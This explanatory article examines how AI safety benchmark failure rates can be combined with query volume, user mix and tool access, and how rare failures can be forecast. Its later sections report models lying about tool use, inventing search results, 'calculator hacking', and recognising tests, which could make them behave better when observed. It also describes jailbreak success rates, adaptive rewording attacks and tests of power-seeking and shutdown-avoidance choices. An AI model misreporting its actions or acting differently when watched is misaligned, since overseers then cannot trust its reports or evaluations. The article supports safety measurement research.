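# Weighting AI Safety Evaluations by Scale of Use and Connected Systems

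## What safety evaluations measure and what they leave out

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model does things that could hurt people, such as helping with a crime or giving dangerous medical advice. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and usually publish the results in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks. University groups and nonprofits also build tests. The best-known tests are for large language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and most are scored by the percentage of test questions on which the model misbehaved.

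That percentage is the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion do, and whether the model can only write text or can also send emails and move money. For some purposes this is fine, just as a car's stopping distance doesn't depend on how many cars the maker has sold. But a regulator deciding which faulty brake to investigate first would want the sales figures. People now send language models billions of queries a day, according to *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), and at that volume even rare failures will happen.

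### How a benchmark works

Much of this testing relies on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts (the messages sent to the model) plus a rule for scoring the answers. Testers send each prompt to the model, typically once or a few times, and a judge marks every answer as acceptable or not. The judge can be a person, a program that searches for telltale phrases, or a second language model with written instructions. The score is the share of answers marked unacceptable, though some benchmarks report the share marked acceptable instead.

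OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations representative of difficult cases from real use and built around situations that OpenAI's existing models were not yet handling well. The score is the share of cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. OpenAI tested the model without the finished product's system-level safeguards. It had moved to hard cases because its models were getting close to full marks on an earlier set, and a test that every model passes can't show whether a new model is better than the last. But a collection of hard cases doesn't resemble a normal day's traffic, and OpenAI states, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic."

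Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or only on a pass/fail proportion. In 68%, the test is one message and one answer, although real conversations often run much longer. Only 36 distinguish minor harms from serious ones, and only 14 of those include a principled reason for where they draw the lines. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and call their exact counts indicative, but the pattern is too lopsided for coding mistakes to explain.

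### The terms and the arithmetic

A hazard is a way a model can cause harm. A tendency to give wrong drug doses is a hazard even in a model that nobody uses. Exposure is how much contact people and systems have with the hazard. Measures of exposure include queries, users, time spent, and actions by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools). Severity is how much harm one failure does.

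The failure rate is the share of responses to a stated set of queries that show the unwanted behaviour. It depends heavily on the set, so the same model may fail on 10% of one set and on almost none of another. When the queries are written to make the model fail, the failure rate is called the attack success rate.

An attack success rate depends on which attacks the testers try, what they count as success and how many attempts each attack gets. Published comparisons often set rates side by side even though these conditions differ. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) likens this to claiming that a new drug beats an old one by comparing two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old. Even a precise measurement can be uninformative, since a tester could define failure as any answer containing the word "hibiscus", measure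 it perfectly and learn nothing about safety.

To get from a failure rate to an amount of harm, sort everything that users send to a model into types, and label the types k. Then, over a day or any other period,

**expected harm = Σₖ N × qₖ × pₖ × hₖ**

Here N is the total number of queries, qₖ is the share that are of type k, pₖ is the failure rate on that type, and hₖ is the mean harm per failure of that type. The Σ means adding up the product for every type. Without hₖ, the product N × qₖ × pₖ is the expected number of failures of type k.

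Of the terms in that line, a benchmark estimates only pₖ, and even pₖ depends on more than the model. In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported tests of Claude Opus 5 on its own site, claude.ai, and through the API, which outside software uses to reach the model. The model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where it receives standing safety instructions before the user's message, than through the API without them. Anthropic saw the same kind of improvement in September with Claude Mythos 5.1. A company that builds its own app on the API therefore can't assume the app will have the failure rate measured on claude.ai.

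Price acts mostly on N, since a cheap or free model attracts more queries, though it also changes who is asking. The user population determines qₖ, the mix of things people ask about, and also affects hₖ. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) collected health and money advice from three leading models and had another language model rate its safety on a seven-point scale. When the judge had no information about the user, the answers averaged about 5, or "safe". When it also saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user with several compounding problems, such as debt, illness and isolation, the same answers averaged about 3, or "somewhat unsafe". They didn't validate the ratings against human experts on any scale, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the ratings fell for all three models and both subjects.

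The integration surface is the set of tools, data, permissions and other systems that a deployed model can read from or act on. It raises hₖ, because a mistake does more damage when the model can delete files. It also changes qₖ, because a model that reads incoming email receives kinds of input that a plain chatbot never does.

For deliberate misuse, hₖ depends partly on what the person could have done without the model. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that current tests ask people to judge a model's outputs but seldom measure how much harm a person could do with those outputs. They propose measuring "harmful capability uplift", which is people's performance on a harmful task with the model's help divided by their performance with ordinary tools such as web search. In practice, the test uses a safe stand-in for the harmful task. A ratio of 1 means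 the model gave no advantage over ordinary tools, even if its answer looked alarming to the judge.

### Two models and two correct answers

Suppose Model A fails on 10% of harmful requests and answers 1 million queries a day. Model B fails on 1% of harmful requests and answers 500 million a day. For both, 0.1% of queries are harmful requests, and the average failure does the same damage.

| | Model A | Model B |
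|---|---|---|
| Queries per day | 1 million | 500 million |
| Harmful queries per day | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Failure rate on harmful queries | 10% | 1% |
| Failures per day | 100 | 5,000 |
| Failures per million queries | 100 | 10 |

Suppose AI system A fails on 10% of its 1,000 daily queries, and system B fails on 1% of its 500,000. A school choosing between them should pick B, because each query is a tenth as likely to go wrong. A regulator with a small staff should look at B first, because it fails 50 times as often in a day. Halving B's failure rate would prevent 2,500 failures a day, while eliminating A's failures would prevent 100. At its current volume, B would need a failure rate of 0.02% to match A's daily total.

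Both answers are correct, but using one for the other's purpose can cause harm. If the regulator were alarmed by B's total and moved all of B's users to A, daily failures from that traffic would rise from 5,000 to 50,000.

The totals also depend on both models receiving the same mix of queries. If 5% of A's queries were harmful, perhaps because A had a reputation for answering anything, A would also fail 5,000 times a day. The benchmark scores don't measure what share of each model's queries is harmful.

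### Attack rates and ordinary traffic

B's 1% failure rate applies only to harmful requests, which make up 0.1% of its 500 million daily queries. Multiplying that rate by all 500 million queries gives 5 million failures a day, which is a thousand times too many.

The same mistake is worse with attack success rates, because the prompts are written to break models. In one of its tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get a model past its safety training) that other AI models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Those earlier models unsurprisingly did worse on them, and OpenAI cautions that their scores don't represent performance on real traffic.

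To estimate how common jailbreaks are in real use, Yu and colleagues take a figure from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot interactions in which 9,845 of 1,039,785 queries (just under 1%) matched prominent jailbreak patterns. Multiplying a jailbreak success rate by all traffic would therefore overstate the number of successful jailbreaks about a hundredfold, even if the average user were as good at attacking models as a professional tester. The other 99% of queries must still be counted, with their own failure rate, because a model can give a harmful answer to an innocent question.

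### Putting the missing terms back

Yu and colleagues propose that benchmark authors at least multiply by prevalence:

**calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × in-the-wild prevalence**

In the notation above, this is pₖ × qₖ, if every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a failure. They try it on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, with prevalences from WildChat. The model failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm prompts and 19.4% of prompts for sexual content, a ninefold difference. But sexual content accounted for 5.93% of real queries and self-harm for 0.05%, so the estimated frequencies are about 1 in 90 queries for sexual content and 1 in 90,000 for self-harm, a thousandfold difference. WildChat's users aren't a representative sample, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, but only an enormous bias could erase a gap that large. Self-harm could still be the greater concern because of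 its severity, since one bad answer to a suicidal person may do more harm than a great many sexual stories.

Yu and colleagues also estimate the legal liability in one case. In a published benchmark, about 0.6% of jailbreaks that asked for copyrighted material succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply this by the 1% of queries that are jailbreaks, a rough 0.2% chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, 3.65 million queries a year (a platform with 1,000 daily users) and a typical damages award of $31,591. The expected liability is on the order of $10,000 a year. With a million daily users, it would be on the order of $10 million, with no change in the model or its benchmark score. Several of the inputs are crude. The lawsuit figure, for instance, is the number of federal copyright cases divided by an estimate of takedown notices.

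Yu and colleagues' closest match to Models A and B comes from a small benchmark of how chatbots respond to American teenagers in distress. In scenarios involving a suicide attempt, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the same failure rate, with 12.5% of each model's replies rated below "good" on a scale of counselling skills. Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's reach among teenagers at 59% and Claude's at 3%. After weighting by exposure and severity, they estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm is about 14 times Claude Sonnet 5's.

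GPT-5.6 Sol reaches nearly 20 times as many teenagers as the other model but has 14 times the estimated harm, which implies that its replies fell less far short on average. On these estimates, it is somewhat better for any one teenager to talk to but a much bigger problem overall. The difference in quality may be noise, because a language model graded the replies and agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of a sample of 30, but the difference in audience is almost certainly real. The calculation assumes that teenagers use each service equally often and for the same problems, and it doesn't count anyone who actually came to harm.

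Some safety researchers distrust this kind of calculation. Dobbe (2022), whom Yu and colleagues cite, argues that AI failures arise from the interplay of software, people and institutions, and that multiplying probabilities may be the wrong way to analyze them. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear plants and aircraft have the same problem, and that engineers in those fields still use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the biggest contributors to risk. They concede that harm may not be proportional to the number of failures. Twice as many failures on extremist material could do far more than twice the damage if the material spreads, in which case hₖ rises with exposure.

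The reply seems right but incomplete. Very rough inputs can still show a 50-fold difference between two models, though not a twofold one. Developers and regulators would still have to collect the inputs and agree on what to do with them. The question is whether risk assessments of AI models should count how many queries a model answers, what it costs, who uses it, and which tools and systems it can act on, as well as how often it fails per test prompt.

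## Query volume and rare failures

Doubling a model's traffic doubles its expected failures if the mix of queries stays the same. Predicting the number of failures requires a failure rate, however, and evaluators often see no failures in safety tests. If they assume a failure rate of zero because a model passed a thousand test prompts, they will predict no failures in a billion queries, which is far too optimistic.

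### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model's true failure rate is p and testers send it n prompts. If the answers are independent, the chance that all n are acceptable is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean result, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

**p ≈ 3/n**

The final step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and 3/n is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule when they read of a complication rate of zero or when a procedure has not yet gone disastrously wrong for them.

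A thousand clean answers therefore leave an upper bound of about 0.3% on the failure rate. At that rate, a billion similar queries would produce 3 million failures, but this is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. Treating an upper limit as a forecast has caused trouble in medicine. When a side effect turns up only after a drug goes on sale, regulators want companies to use the rule of three to estimate its frequency from the earlier trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that this can make the side effect look more common than it is.

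How bad is this for existing safety benchmarks? Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated the chance that a model with a given failure rate would get through a test without a single failure:

| True failure rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
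| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and the largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100. Kaur uses these sizes partly to defend benchmarks. A model that fails on 1% of harmful requests would almost certainly fail at least once in 520 prompts, so a result of no failures on AdvBench is good evidence that a model's failure rate is lower than that. The same result is almost no evidence against a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, because a model with that rate would pass all 520 prompts 95% of the time.

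The bound also gets looser when the prompts resemble one another. Benchmarks often include many prompts written from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Statisticians correct for this by dividing n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to roughly 1%. Clustering always weakens a clean result, though Kaur cautions that this correction is approximate.

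The bound covers only queries like those in the test. Suppose all 1,000 test prompts were harmful requests and 0.1% of traffic is harmful, as for Models A and B. In a billion ordinary queries, the bound would then be at most 3,000 failures on the million harmful ones, with no limit on failures among the other 999 million. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries.

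### The chance of at least one failure

For the worst harms, such as a usable recipe for a weapon, people care less about the count than about whether it happens at all. The chance of at least one failure in n independent queries is one minus the chance of none:

**P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If a system has a failure rate p of one in a million and receives n = 1,000,000 queries, the probability of no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−np), which here is e⁻¹, or about 0.37. The chance of at least one failure is therefore about 63%.

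The expected number of failures, np, is exactly 1 here, but an average of one failure doesn't make a failure certain. A footnote in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* makes this mistake with the same numbers by approximating the probability of at least one failure as np. That approximation is fine when np is well below 1 but poor when it reaches 1. If the model handles a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, about 37% of days will pass without a failure, and some of the others will have two or more.

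A failure that occurs an average of once per million queries has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3 million queries, as the rule of three implies, and a 99.995% chance in 10 million. A service with a billion queries a day would have about 1,000 such failures daily. At that volume, calculating the chance of at least one failure is informative only for failures with a rate of around one in a billion.

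### Asking the same question many times

So far p has been one number for a whole set of queries, but each query has its own chance of going wrong, which a single answer can easily hide. Language models choose their words partly at random, with the amount of randomness controlled by a setting called temperature, so a model may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, matched the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt in 92.5% of cases. The majority verdict also misses rare failures, because one harmful answer in 20 doesn't change it.

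*Estimating Tail Risks* sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests, none of which contained a jailbreak. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. Over 10,000 random answers to each, 74% of the requests produced a harmful answer at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five models on this test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

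Those percentages count requests that went wrong at least once, so they don't measure how often an answer goes wrong. They are also accurate only if the judge is very reliable. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 10,000 harmless answers, by the same formula as before. The paper acknowledges that model judges make mistakes. False alarms could account for Olmo's whole rise, but probably not for most of Llama's, since the same judge flagged only 17.9% of Olmo's requests after the same number of answers.

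Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, used repeated answers to estimate failures at a given volume. The idea comes from electronics, where engineers overheat and shake components to bring out faults early. Broadwater took about 90 prompts from a safety benchmark called AIR-BENCH 2024, five for each of 18 kinds of risk, including fraud, privacy violations and weapons. Four models answered them: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. Each model answered every prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8, and a fifth model graded the answers. The share of bad answers gives an estimate of p, and for Q queries,

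**expected failures = Q × p**

On a conventional short test with three answers per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS scored 0.989. With 100 answers per prompt at temperature 0, the two looked much further apart, but how far depended on what Broadwater counted as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma, failures per 100,000 queries | GPT-OSS, failures per 100,000 queries | Ratio |
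|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5,361 | 1,262 | 4.25 |
| Harmful content, or no explicit refusal | 19,504 | 1,715 | 11.37 |
| Either of those, or gibberish | 19,504 | 7,821 | 2.49 |

The grader's instructions were to fail any answer to a request with harmful intent unless it explicitly refused, even if the answer was safe and ethical. Gemma answered without an explicit refusal 14% of the time and GPT-OSS less than 0.5%, so counting those answers as failures makes Gemma look far worse. GPT-OSS produced gibberish in 6% of its answers and Gemma in none, so counting gibberish as a failure narrows the gap.

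With equal traffic, Gemma has more failures than GPT-OSS under all three definitions. If GPT-OSS receives between 2.5 and 11.4 times Gemma's traffic, the ranking depends on the definition. For example, if GPT-OSS receives 500,000 of these queries and Gemma 100,000, GPT-OSS has more failures when only harmful content counts (6,310 against 5,361). If missing refusals also count, Gemma has more than twice as many (19,504 against 8,575). If gibberish counts as well, GPT-OSS has more again (39,105 against 19,504).

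A regulator ranking models by expected failures should define "failure" before looking at the traffic figures. It would be even better to count each kind of failure separately and weight it by severity, since some failures, such as a page of gibberish, seldom hurt anyone.

The repeated answers can't be the only reason the gap between the models appeared, although Broadwater credits them with revealing it. Three answers per prompt give a noisier estimate of the average failure rate than a hundred do, but they estimate the same average. Gemma should have scored about 0.88 on the short test, going by the labels from the longer one. It scored 0.978, and the difference is too large to be noise, so something else must have changed between the tests, perhaps the grading. The extra answers do provide a usable failure rate for each prompt.

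The failure counts are also limited because both models in the table are small. All the prompts were risky, so Q must be the number of similarly risky queries, not a service's total traffic. A sample of 100 answers per prompt is too small to rule out rare failures, since the upper bound on a prompt's failure rate is still 3% even if all 100 answers are clean. Broadwater also treats every answer as an independent trial, and concedes that the margins of error will be too narrow if failures are linked.

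### Forecasting the worst query

A developer whose model will receive a billion queries can't test that many beforehand. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what will happen in a large deployment from a small test in which nothing went wrong. They start with the elicitation probability, the chance that one fixed query produces the unwanted behaviour when the model answers it once. Two jailbreaks that both failed in testing might have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 500 and 1 in a billion, but a pass/fail score would be the same for both.

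From the elicitation probabilities of n queries, Jones and colleagues define three measures of risk. Worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them, or roughly how well the best jailbreak will work. Behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold, such as 50%, so it counts queries that work routinely. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one bad answer if the model answers every query once:

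**aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)**

This is the at-least-one-failure formula with a separate p for each query. The resulting probability can be close to 100% even when no single query reliably causes a failure.

All three depend mostly on the few most dangerous queries, and the most dangerous query in a billion is unlikely to be in a test of a thousand. To estimate how dangerous it will be, Jones and colleagues first convert each elicitation probability p into a score:

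**ψ = −log(−log p)**

The logarithms are natural. A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, one in a thousand has −1.93, a half has 0.37 and 90% has 2.25. The score rises with the probability and has no upper or lower limit, so a line drawn through the scores can be extended indefinitely, and every point on it still converts to a probability between 0 and 1.

Next they look at how quickly queries thin out towards the top. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records, shows that for many distributions log S is nearly a straight line at the high end:

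log S(ψ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because fewer queries reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test by ordinary least squares. They argue that elicitation probabilities behave this way, using an analogy with how a model's errors shrink during training. They check the claim by experiment but don't prove it.

To extend the line to n queries, let Q(n) be the score that one query in n exceeds. (This Q has nothing to do with Broadwater's query count.) By definition S is 1/n at that score, and log(1/n) is −log n, so

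−log n = aQ(n) + b

aQ(n) = −log n − b

**Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a**

Jones and colleagues print log n − b in this formula. The minus sign is apparently an error, since the formula doesn't follow from the line before it. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026), a later paper that tests their method, has log n + b. Inverting the score turns the forecast back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−Q)).

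For example, suppose the fitted line has a = −5 and b = −16. For 1,000 queries, log n is 6.91 and Q is −1.82, which gives an elicitation probability of 0.2%. For 100,000 queries, Q is −0.90 and the probability is about 9%. So a developer whose worst observed jailbreak worked once in 500 attempts could expect one that works about once in 11 attempts. With the printed sign, the same line would give 99% for the worst of 1,000 queries, which contradicts the data used to fit the line.

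### How good the forecasts were

In their main experiment, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had a version of Claude without the usual refusals write 100,000 queries on each. They measured how likely four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each) were to reply with one particular sentence of harmful instructions. A language model assigns a probability to every word it might write next, so they could calculate this without collecting thousands of answers. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 queries and compared its forecasts with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 others.

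When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test and deployment sizes, the share was 72%. The straight-line method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, had an average error of 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, compared with 2.4 for a simpler "log-normal" method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores. The straight-line forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the log-normal forecast in 72%. Forecasts that are too low can lead to the release of an unsafe model.

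An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50. If 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average for the mean to reach 1.7. This is less alarming because most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecasts were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. Mistaking one in a million for one in a billion hardly matters for a single query, but it would matter over billions of them.

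The method did better on a more realistic version of the task. Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted any answer that contained a telltale keyword. The average error fell to 0.17, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. When no test query worked more than half the time but some later query did, the method correctly predicted this 75% of the time. The experiment went up to only 10,000 queries.

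The researchers also tested the method on behaviour that no user asks for. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of standing instructions, like those a company might write for a sales or legal assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being shut down. The method's forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the log-normal method.

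These simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test. Going from a thousand test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. The line has to stay straight for that whole distance, and nobody has checked that it does, though Jones and colleagues correctly point out that this is only a little further along a logarithmic plot.

### Cheaper ways to measure small probabilities

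Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence because collecting enough answers to measure harm in general was too expensive. Seeing a one-in-a-million failure even a few times takes several million answers. *Estimating Tail Risks* needs fewer because it alters the model's internal activity so that harmful answers become more common. It then weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This corrects for the alteration, so the weighted average estimates the original model's failure rate. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

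The paper then used its estimates to extend the forecasting work. It took 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests, put 30% in a test set and 70% in a simulated deployment, and predicted fairly well how likely the deployment was to contain a query above a given level of risk. This prediction was easy because the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test set, and the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both.

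Several newer methods address the same problem. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses only the original model. It monitors answers as the model generates them and takes more samples from the openings that look most likely to end badly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) helps developers find out whether extra training has made a rare failure rarer. Two thousand answers from each version typically contain no failures, so the rule of three puts both rates below 0.15% but can't show which is lower. ALE exaggerates the failure until it is common enough to measure, then uses that measurement to estimate the original rates.

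Such estimates are hard to check because ordinary sampling can't provide the true value for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to score them that still works when an estimate is exactly zero and can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

### What breaks the forecasts

Better measurements of the test queries don't help if the deployment queries are different. Jones and colleagues assume that both come from the same source. That was true in their misuse experiment, where the same model wrote all the queries on a topic from the same instructions, but real traffic is much more mixed.

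Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real WildChat prompts labeled "toxic", measuring the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large miss, a line based on 250 prompts underestimated the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60.

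They trace the error to several causes. The line is fitted to only a few top scores, so it is noisy, which usually makes the forecast too high. The tail may also bend, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The most serious problem is a rare kind of query that the test misses. In one of their experiments, an especially effective type of attack made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. A line fitted to a test set without them describes only the ordinary prompts, and fitting it more carefully will not reveal the others.

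An outright mismatch between test prompts and deployment prompts does similar damage. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the rest, the squared error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Developers can reduce the mismatch by testing on real past conversations, at least until users start doing something new.

Their own remedy is to change the model instead of the forecast. They train it until its worst failures fall close to the line, which cut the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings and by about 3 on the toxic prompts. They acknowledge the obvious danger that a model could learn to get better risk scores without becoming safer. They checked for this in one setting, a game in which the model has to keep a password secret. The risk score covers only the first word of the reply, so they read further.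 The original model leaked the password in 388 of 8,064 longer replies, and the retrained one in none.

Attackers who adapt are harder to deal with than the simulated attackers in the misuse experiment, who never saw the model's replies and so couldn't learn from them. A real attacker rewords a failed request and tries again, and small changes in wording can greatly increase the chance of a harmful answer. *Estimating Tail Risks* had another model reword harmful requests 25 times each, with no attempt to trick anyone. For one request, about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from a model called Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand. An estimate based only on the original wording can therefore be far too low for an attacker who makes 25 attempts.

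Adaptive testing also affects how defenders count trials. If an expert sends a hundred probes and bases each one on the last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial. If all of those probes fail, they therefore don't give the 3% upper bound that a hundred independent failed prompts would. To get more trials, testers have to start again from scratch with someone else.

The rule of three, the at-least-one-failure formula and the aggregate risk calculation all assume that failures are independent. The expected number of failures doesn't depend on this assumption, because N × p is right on average even if failures cluster. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025), which predicts how many answers a prompt will take to produce an unsafe one, notes that even a model's repeated answers to one prompt aren't always independent. Deployment creates stronger links between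 failures, such as a faulty update that reaches every user at once. Insurers with many customers on the same model worry about this too.

Suppose again that a model fails once in a million queries and answers a million a day, but that its failures come in batches of 100 because someone posts a working jailbreak and others copy it. The average is still one failure a day, but a batch arrives on only about one day in a hundred. The chance of any failure on a given day is therefore about 1%, compared with 63% if failures were independent. A developer watching the model for 30 days would have about a 74% chance of seeing no failures. After those 30 million clean answers, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one failure in 10 million, a tenth of the true rate.

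## Failure rates in ordinary use

Multiplying a failure rate by a billion queries gives a sensible estimate of total failures only if the rate was measured on similar queries. After release, the developer can easily measure such a rate by counting the bad replies in a random sample of real conversations. But the developer has to decide whether the model is safe enough before release, when there are no real conversations to sample.

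The developer does have records of conversations with the previous model, though. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replay those conversations with the new model, a method they call deployment simulation.

### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep everything before each message and delete everything after it.
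2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list of known ones, and freeze the instructions for the language model that grades each kind. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

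Freezing the graders stops a developer from changing the definition of a failure to suit the results. Broadwater's comparison of Gemma and GPT-OSS showed how much that definition can matter.

The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the simulation can't capture how users would react to that reply. In early experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

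The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the others were forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team publicly registered forecasts before the release, improved the simulation afterward, and registered new forecasts the day before looking at the results, so the final forecasts were blind, though some were made after the release.

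Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when asked to sort conversations into tests and real use, labelled as tests 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and close to 100% of traditional evaluations. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, that test will understate its failure rate in ordinary use.

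### How good the forecasts were

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation's forecasts of this with those from the hard prompts OpenAI already used in its system cards. The hard prompts cover nine kinds of harmful content, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Over all 27, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

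Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model passed every prompt, so the test couldn't predict whether the failure rate would rise or fall. On the other ten comparisons, the simulation was right nine times, only two more than the hard prompts. The extremism misses still count against the hard prompts, because the rate in real traffic rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1 and the test didn't detect the increase.

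Exposure weighting needs the rate itself. Here are five of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, chosen to show both good and bad ones:

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
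| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools, which includes inventing search results, became three times as common, and the simulation predicted this increase almost exactly. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched for something. A billion replies would include 17,000 cases at the forecast rate and 352,000 at the actual rate.

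Overall, the simulation predicted GPT-5.4's rates about as well as simply assuming they would be the same as GPT-5.2's. The study's first registered hypothesis was that the simulation would do better, and the results didn't support it (p = 0.66). If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would look at least this good about two times in three.

The study also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates, on a logarithmic scale and across three releases. Any forecast that puts these behaviours in roughly the right order will score well, because the most common is over a hundred times as frequent as the rarest. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that copies GPT-5.2's rates.

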